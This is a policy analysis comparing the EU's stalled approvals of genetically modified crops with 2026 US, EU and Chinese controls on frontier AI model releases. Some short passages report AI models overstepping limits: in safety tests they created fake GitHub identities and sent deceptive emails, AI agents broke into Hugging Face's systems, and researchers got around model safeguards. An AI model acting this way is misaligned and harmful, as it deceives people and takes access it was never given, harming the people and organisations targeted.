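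Zilberman and colleagues cite an American review from 2010 which found that consumers received 10–40% of the economic gains from GM crops, and the companies that developed them received 20–70%. But consumers gain through slightly cheaper commodities, whose cost is a small part of the price of food, so hardly anyone notices the gain and nobody campaigns for it.

The European Commission's 2010 survey found much higher approval of medical uses than of GM food. Approval was 64% for gene therapy and 58% for growing organs for people in animals that carry human genes, an idea that had been even less popular than GM food in 1996. The comparison slightly overstates the preference for medical uses, because respondents could approve of them on condition that strict laws applied, and most who approved chose that answer. The survey didn't offer that option for GM food, which EU law already regulates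 very strictly.

The survey also described two hypothetical apples that resisted disease and needed less pesticide. One had a gene from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, and the other had a gene from a wild apple.

| | GM food in general | Apple with a gene from another species | Apple with a wild apple gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 27% | 33% | 55% |
| Think it safe | 27% | 37% | 53% |
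| Think it unnatural | 76% | 78% | 57% |

Telling people about the pesticide savings raised support by only six points, while taking the gene from a wild apple raised it by another 22. The questions differed slightly in wording, but the gap is large. It suggests that a visible benefit alone would not have won public support for GM food, because people also cared about where the gene came from. When the social scientists tested what predicted support for GM food, the best predictor was whether people thought it safe, and perceived benefit had a smaller effect.

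These results fit the 2026 law surprisingly well, since it relaxes the rules only for plants without foreign DNA. The match may be partly luck, because few voters knew about the law. In 2025 only 37% of people had heard of new techniques such as genome editing in food production. Still, the match means that ministers who voted for the law were not going against a settled public view.

### How the explanations combine

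The explanation that fits best starts with distrust and campaigning in the late 1990s, which made GM food a liability for ministers and supermarkets. Shoppers gained nothing from GM food, so nobody defended it, but livestock farmers wanted GM feed and got it. The voting rules then preserved this outcome after the anger had faded. No single factor explains the deadlock. Without the voting rules, the anger would probably have led to outright bans or, later, approvals. The rules alone would have produced ordinary decisions, as they do for nearly everything else.

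Trade protection is an unlikely motive for a policy that lets in tens of millions of tonnes of foreign soya, and a fixed European culture cannot explain a change that took a few years. Explanations also conflict over whether hostile opinion causes bans or follows from them. In 2010 support was generally higher where farmers grew GM crops and lower where governments had banned them. Swinnen and Vandemoortele suggest that people may come to accept products they can buy and distrust products their government forbids. This effect may not be strong, because support in Spain fell from 66% in 1996 to 35% in 2010 even though farmers there grew GM maize throughout.

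The relative importance of each cause is much less certain. The beef scandal, the arrival of GM soya, the campaigns and the supermarket withdrawals all happened within about three years in only 15 countries, so no statistical method can cleanly separate their effects.

### Disagreement about values

Another explanation is that governments disagree about questions science cannot settle, such as what kind of farming they want, how much uncertainty to accept and whether some interventions in nature are wrong, and that the system reflects their disagreement. On this view, the deadlock is not a fault, as the other explanations assume, and a minister who votes against a safe soybean has not made a mistake. Mampuys argues that decision-makers should deal openly with both facts and values.

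The outcomes support this reading more than critics usually admit. Most governments opposed letting farmers grow maize 1507, and farmers are still not allowed to grow it. On imports, more governments have typically voted for a crop than against it, and the crops get their permits. Both outcomes are roughly what a simple majority vote would have produced. The gene-editing law also suggests that governments are not merely hostile to biotechnology and can distinguish between techniques when they have to decide on a general rule.

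Masip, Sabalza and colleagues, in *Paradoxical EU agricultural policies on genetically engineered crops*, take the opposite view and call the result contradictory and unworkable. Their complaint about consistency is only partly fair. A country can reasonably object to growing a crop on its own land while accepting imported meal made from it. It is harder to justify in principle objecting to the meal in committee while relying on the Commission to let it in.

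The democratic reading is strongest for the national opt-outs, because an elected government refuses a crop for its own territory and its voters know who is responsible. It is weakest for the committee votes, because governments don't have to explain or publish them. Disagreement about values also doesn't obviously entitle a country to decide what its neighbours grow, yet some governments voted against maize 1507 after banning it at home.

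## Government control over frontier AI releases in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the United States government went from opposing almost all AI regulation to deciding, in two cases, when the public could use a new model. It did so without a law requiring approval before release. European Union law requires such approval for genetically modified crops but not for AI models. China has required companies to register public AI services since 2023.

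### From Mythos to the June order

In April the American AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model to only a small group of technology companies. According to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic held the model back because of its ability to find and potentially exploit weaknesses in software. That ability can help defenders repair their systems, but also help attackers break in.

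On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which companies would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The FDA, the American drug regulator, must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. President Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the draft, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). Even that draft had ruled out mandatory licensing, so drug-style approval had little chance by then.

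Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The review is therefore partly a way to give defenders time, which is easier to justify than asking a company to prove a model safe.

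The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to its final clause, but that clause does not ban licensing either. Another clause prevents companies from using the order to claim rights in court, and a third preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

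### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

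The Commerce Department acted after another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters, cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

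Anthropic disputed the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a single narrow technique, which officials had described only verbally and which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. If so, withdrawing Fable hindered attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not check either account.

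The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind, for example to tell a chip-equipment maker that it needs a licence to supply a particular Chinese customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found several problems with this:

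- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

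Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so challengers have only narrow arguments such as this one.

The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned the next day. The public still does not know whether a particular safeguard led the government to lift the controls.

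### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

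OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It also reported that in its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

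The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch the next day. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light.

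### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was ready, and the next day it went through the details with selected companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and nobody outside the process knew who the "trusted partners" would be or whether they could include allied governments.

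Public information about the framework comes from people familiar with the meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" is clearly defined. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, reviews it, and the company's own employees may have limited access to it during the review.

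Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be exempt from review. This spares small developers, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry American officials most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An American review could not have delayed those releases. Some open-model developers fear that the exemption will hurt them, because customers may prefer products that the government has reviewed.

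Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But a company should be able to find out who decides, how long a decision takes and what happens to a model that does badly, and publishing those details would not help hackers. The framework is not classified, according to The Next Web, and in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

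### Voluntary review or licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the libertarian Cato Institute both think the United States now has a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic had also been fighting the Defense Department since February over its designation as a "supply chain risk". The think tank fears that a president could use secret reviews to punish enemies or favour friends, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

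*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for Cato (Londoño, 2026), argues that the arrangement may be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA has to work under a statute, give technical reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private with no published standard to meet.

The government says that companies take part by choice and that it stepped in only over a specific security threat. The threat was real. Anthropic had itself restricted Mythos Preview, and it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given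 them internet access and turned off key safeguards, so ordinary users would have been less likely to see this behaviour. A reviewer would still want to know about it before a launch.

Some of the year's worst incidents, however, began inside companies. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an episode that began when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. A review that starts shortly before launch comes too late to prevent such an incident.

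The licensing label fits the facts better than the White House's denial. Anthropic was under a literal licence requirement for 18 days, and OpenAI held back a finished product until officials were satisfied. But the critics overstate the link between refusal and retaliation. Londoño writes that companies that refuse the tests can expect retaliation, yet Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch. If that is right, cooperating with the review gave the company no protection afterwards, which is arguably worse than retaliation for refusing.

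Two cases from one summer also cannot show how the system normally works. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through it or how long they waited.

### The task force and the bills in Congress

At the end of September, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). By early December, the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by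 the end of the year.

Congress has introduced many AI bills but passed none into law. As of mid-September, 11 had cleared committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached a floor vote (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, one member wanted an AI "kill switch" and another wanted to ban superintelligence, but neither proposal had a date for a vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require outside audits and incident reports and override state laws on how companies develop models, according to the consultancy EY.

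The proposals pending in December go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. None would override stricter state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as putting the administration's current practice into law. All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again.

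### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, these companies have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that offer free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a "systemic risk".

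The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The company developing it must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Companies must run safety tests on all these models, including simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

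None of this requires a company to get permission before releasing its model, whereas a GM soybean needs approval before it can be sold. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, comes a little closer to a gate. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission a report on the model's risks at about the time of release, but they do not need its approval.

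The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and national governments have no vote on individual models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

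Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also postponed the rules for AI inside products, such as toys, that already have their own EU safety laws. Those rules will apply from August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Legally this is a filing, but officials test the model and can ask for changes, and in practice companies wait for acceptance before launching. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end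 of 2024.

The tests mainly assess the content of a model's answers. Under the technical standard that guides them, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions are about politics. Research models and tools that a company uses only internally do not need to register, so a model with dangerous hacking capabilities could in principle go unregistered as long as the public cannot use it.

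### The gates compared

The table sets out the four arrangements as they stood in early December 2026, except for the export controls, which applied only in June.

| Gate | Legal basis | Who decides | Evidence standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Executive order of 2 June 2026 and an unpublished framework | The NSA director decides which models are covered; several officials review them | Classified tests of hacking ability; no public pass mark | None under the order |
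| US export controls, 12–30 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations | Commerce Secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; evidence not published | Narrow court challenge, or private negotiation |
| EU duties for general-purpose models (no prior approval) | AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 | European Commission, through its AI Office | The company's own tests, which the Commission can check | EU courts |
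| Chinese registration | Interim Measures of 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment, mostly of the model's answers | No special procedure in the measures |

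## How far the GMO case is a precedent for frontier AI

The EU's GMO regime could be a precedent for frontier AI in two ways. Governments could require approval before a company releases a model, and those approvals could then stall for years, as they have for GM seed in Europe. An approval requirement is quite plausible, because people are worried, alarming incidents have already happened, and nobody has settled how much proof of safety is enough. Years of delay are less likely, because no law makes 27 governments vote on individual models, and companies replace models too quickly for an application to sit unnoticed for that long.

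### Who has drawn the comparison

*Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay on the AI policy site AI Pulse, calls GM crops "a precautionary tale for AI governance". Its introduction to the crops would fit AI equally well: a generation of publicly funded research, mostly American companies, large promised benefits, a long history in science fiction, and a few commentators warning of planet-wide catastrophe. The essay also says that most scientists consider GM crops safe, and this is where the likeness to AI is weakest.

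Campaigners for a pause in AI development have drawn encouragement from the same history. In 2023 one of them, who had joined several AI protests, spent 70–80 hours reading about GM crops, surveyed six historians and spent about ten more hours on social movements. The study attributes the reversal of European policy to small protests, alarming news and sympathetic ministers, and says it took about three years despite opposition from a rich industry. It concludes that similar protests could change opinion on AI, but that an American pause would be hard to win soon because no party in power wanted one.

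That obstacle has shrunk. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that after the November 2026 elections, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for her party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, take American drug approval as their model rather than the European regime for crops. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They argue that it works for medicines because regulators can identify each molecule and its developer, observe the trials, and know which harms to look for, such as liver damage.

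Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Developers and customers can change a model's behaviour through further training, so it is unclear when an altered model counts as a new product. Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they do not rule out an approval regime. American drug regulation began in 1906 by allowing the government to remove products already on sale, and review before sale was added only in the 1930s.

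Critics of precaution draw a more negative lesson. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules designed to manage known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends rules for particular uses of AI instead of general ones. Howell's argument is a good objection to any gate meant to provide certainty. It is weaker against a review for a specific danger that officials can test for, such as the ability to break into computer systems.

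In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, the Australian researchers Powles and Yusoff (2024) recommend their country's gene technology regulator as a model for regulating AI. Its only task is to protect people and the environment. Expert committees advise it, and it consults the public before any modified organism is released into the environment. It also exempts low-risk work so that research can continue. Powles and Yusoff credit this design with insulating decisions from politicians and lobbyists. They give no figures on speed or on the crops approved, so their article is better evidence that such a regulator can exist than that it outperforms Europe's.

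*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research institute RAND, finds no perfect analogue among four earlier technologies. It suggests that genetic engineering may be a useful guide for AI that is widely accessible but dangerous. Its example is laboratory research, where scientists in the 1970s paused certain DNA experiments until a 1975 conference agreed on safety rules. That pause worked because the researchers accepted it, whereas European governments imposed the GM crop halt on unwilling companies.

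### Where the two cases are alike

In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A poll cited by Hashim and colleagues found that American voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

It is less clear how much people care. In a 2023 survey, fewer than one American in 200 named AI as the most important political issue. But a worry can shape policy without being a priority. Few Europeans now mention GM crops unprompted, yet governments still withhold their votes for approval.

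Events that had little to do with GM food helped make it controversial, including mad cow disease and the news in 1997 that Dolly the sheep had been cloned. AI has a more relevant trigger for controversy, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

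The burden of proof could also become as open-ended for AI as it is for GM crops, where an authority can always ask for another study. EFSA can at least compare a GM soybean with an ordinary one, while a new AI model has no conventional counterpart. The obvious substitute is the best model already on sale, and Anthropic used that comparison when it disputed the June export controls. But if each model only has to be about as safe as the last, small increases in danger could add up to a large one.

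There is also no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Tests also tend to cover only the dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Without an agreed test, a regulator might accept whatever evidence a company offers, or keep asking for more whenever the public is nervous.

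Politics has already changed the American standard once. The White House had considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, but the June order allowed only 30 days. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites press reports that President Trump had postponed the signing after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. In the EU, politics seems to have made the GM rules stricter when the rat-feeding study became compulsory. New safety evidence does not seem to explain either change.

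### Where they differ

Shoppers saw no benefit in GM soya, whereas more than a billion people use AI, many for free. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients without losing customers, but a company that withdrew its AI models would lose its business. This demand protects existing models better than future ones, because a gate would apply to the next model, which nobody depends on yet, and people could keep using the ones they have. Familiarity does not necessarily reassure people, since a 2023 YouGov poll found that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than others. Users would probably fight a ban, but they might tolerate a delay in releasing new models.

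An even bigger difference is how governments make decisions. The EU's GM votes deadlock because many governments must agree and each can abstain with little consequence. In the United States the executive branch decides alone, and in the EU the Commission enforces the AI Act without putting each model to the member states, so neither system can produce a "no opinion". A single decision-maker can act arbitrarily, however, as with the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

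Rivalry with China also makes a long American delay less likely. A European ban on GM seed cost farmers some income but gave no advantage to a military rival. AI companies are also far larger than the biotechnology companies were. Monsanto was worth a little over $25 billion in the late 1990s, while three of the technology companies behind frontier AI were together worth almost $5 trillion by 2023. Wealth did not protect the biotechnology industry in Europe, but the shortened American review suggests that AI companies have more influence in Washington.

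Most frontier models come from American companies, so a European gate would resemble the rules on importing GM soya more than the rules on planting GM maize. Businesses that rely on foreign models would press for their approval, as livestock farmers do for GM feed, which usually gets an import permit.

A gate for AI would also be harder to enforce at a border. Officials can test a cargo of maize in port, but people reach AI models over the internet. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by 400%. Vermeer writes that American export controls on strong encryption failed to keep it from determined users and probably cost American software companies sales. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to cut off than software people have already copied. Once someone publishes a model's weights, restricting access to it is about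 as hard as it was for encryption.

EFSA has assessed GM crops for more than twenty years, but neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent body for AI. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The nearest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Without an independent assessor, there is no scientific verdict for politicians to override, or for a company to rely on when a minister becomes suspicious.

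For judging a gate, the most important difference between GM crops and AI is expert opinion. Governments that vote against GM crops usually do so against EFSA's advice, whereas some of the gravest warnings about AI come from leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and from the developers themselves. A government that delayed a model could claim to be following some of the experts, but it would still have to choose among experts who disagree. Vermeer notes that scenarios of AI catastrophe lack the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war.

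### What a five-year wait or a 90-day review would mean

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 120 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, so this pace is not extreme. The table shows how several review periods would affect the company if each review started when a model was ready.

| Review period | Length | Newer models finished before approval |
|---|---|---|
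| Maximum government review under the June 2026 order | 30 days | 0 |
| EU check on whether a gene-edited plant is exempt | about 77 days | 0 |
| Review the White House first considered | 90 days | 0 |
| EU import permit for Bayer's soybean MON 94637 | 860 days | 7 |
| Average EU approval of a GM crop, 1996–2015 | 1,763 days | 14 |

If a gate for frontier AI were as slow as the EU's gate for genetically modified crops, a model would wait nearly five years for approval, and its developer would have replaced it 14 times by then. A crop variety can still be useful after such a delay, and Spanish farmers still plant MON810, which the EU approved in 1998. An AI company would probably not bother to apply, so the gate would in effect be a ban.

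A 90-day review would do far less damage. Each model would reach the public three months late, but so would its successor, so each would still have 120 days on the market before it was replaced, and the delay would not accumulate. Users would wait three months longer for each improvement. The company would lose some of its lead, or all of it if a foreign rival outside the gate were three months behind.

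A 90-day review of frontier models would work only if the reviewers kept to the deadline. The EU's safety assessment of GM crops averaged about five times its six-month target between 1996 and 2015, partly because the clock was sometimes stopped. If a 90-day review overran by the same factor, it would take 15 months, and the company would finish three newer models in that time. The factor is rough because some of those crops entered the system before the European Food Safety Authority existed, but delays like these are why the rules on stopping the clock may matter more than the deadline.

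Even the American limit of 30 days understates the delay to public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that this period comes before a company shares its model with trusted partners, and that public release normally comes after that. Companies would also face many more reviews if officials treated every retrained version as a new product, as the EU treats every stack of GM events.

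The short release cycles of AI models make a long deadlock harder to sustain. Maize 1507 has waited for approval since 2001, with few people outside the company pressing for it. An AI company and its customers would complain within weeks, which would probably create the kind of pressure that sped up the maize approvals of 2009.

### How a gate could harden

In the United States, the voluntary review could become compulsory without a new law. Mondaq's article notes that companies that don't take part risk closer scrutiny on national security grounds and damage to their reputations. Each company that waits for officials to signal approval also makes it harder for the next one to launch without that signal.

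Congress could also create a gate by statute. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Among the bills pending in December, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for testing, according to Hashim and colleagues.

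A more important difference is what happens if officials cannot decide. Under a power to block, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act, a model that meets the standards can be released unless someone blocks it. Under the MONITOR Act, a model without approval stays off the market, so indecision has the same effect as refusal. EU governments keep GM seed out of their fields this way, without ever voting it down. The MONITOR Act's design would be the easiest of these to gridlock, even though it has no committee of governments, because a shortage of reviewers or a cautious official could hold a model back indefinitely.

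The Ban Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Greg Casar, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, would go further and require a permit even to develop "advanced" AI. Wilkins reports that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the definition as the technology improved. An adjustable definition would keep the law from going out of date, but would also let each new administration tighten or loosen the permit requirement without asking Congress.

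Democrats will control Congress from January, though President Trump can still veto their bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply only after 18 months, and the company in the example could finish four more models in that time. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, so an administration might come to rely on them and never build a regular procedure.

The EU has more legal power but has used it gently so far. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement. According to Martino Lena, Hungary, a persistent opponent of GM crops, has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Such teams would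 bring regulators closer to release decisions, but releases would not formally require anyone's consent.

| Route | What would show it under way |
|---|---|
| US voluntary review hardens | Reviews regularly exceed 30 days, or officials punish a company that launches without one |
| Congress requires approval | The new Congress takes up a bill like the MONITOR Act and brings it to a floor vote |
| US emergency powers become routine | The Commerce Department imposes licences on a second company's model |
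| EU enforcement becomes a gate in practice | Companies hold back European launches until the AI Office has responded to their safety reports |
| EU law requires approval | The Commission proposes to amend the AI Act so that a company needs consent before release |

An EU approval requirement for frontier AI would not by itself reproduce the GMO deadlock. Lawmakers would also have to give member states a vote on each model and leave an application undecided when they failed to agree. Member states that had just lost an argument over one dangerous model might well demand such a vote, so a clause granting it would be the one to look for in any amendment.

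### Why AI might need a gate that crops did not

Someone could think the EU's approval system is a mistake for GM crops and still want one for AI. The best reason is that some AI harms could be both very large and permanent. A developer cannot recall a model once thieves have copied its weights, whereas a farmer who regrets planting a GM crop can usually switch to another seed. Carpenter and Ezell, who otherwise favour learning from lighter rules first, concede that this approach is flawed because the worst harms could create conditions that are hard to escape. They suggest that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

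Delaying release also yields more information for AI than for GM crops. After decades of GM crops, another year of studying soybeans adds little. In 30 days, testers can find out whether an AI model can break into widely used software, and defenders can start repairing the flaws. Relying on checks after release is risky because companies have less reason to cooperate once their product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to carry out further studies.

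Critics reply that a gate can delay benefits without reducing the danger. AEI warns that AI rules borrowed from other technologies may target the wrong risks and give the public a false sense of security. That criticism fits the current American review fairly well, since the review exempts some models and starts late. But these flaws are mostly a reason to test earlier and cover more models.

The harm from delay is harder to dismiss. People who would have benefited from a better model are as hard to identify as the children who might have eaten Golden Rice. Some of them would be the defenders the review is meant to help, as OpenAI pointed out when it restricted GPT-5.6. Even a well-founded gate should therefore have a firm deadline, a published standard and a right of appeal.

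A deadline also raises the question of what should happen when officials miss it. If the model may then go on sale, politicians cannot block it by failing to decide, but an overworked office could let a dangerous one through. If the model must wait, that mistake is less likely, but anyone who wants to stop AI for other reasons has an incentive to keep asking questions. Release by default seems clearly better for an imported soybean, because the likely harm is small, but the case for waiting is much stronger for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.
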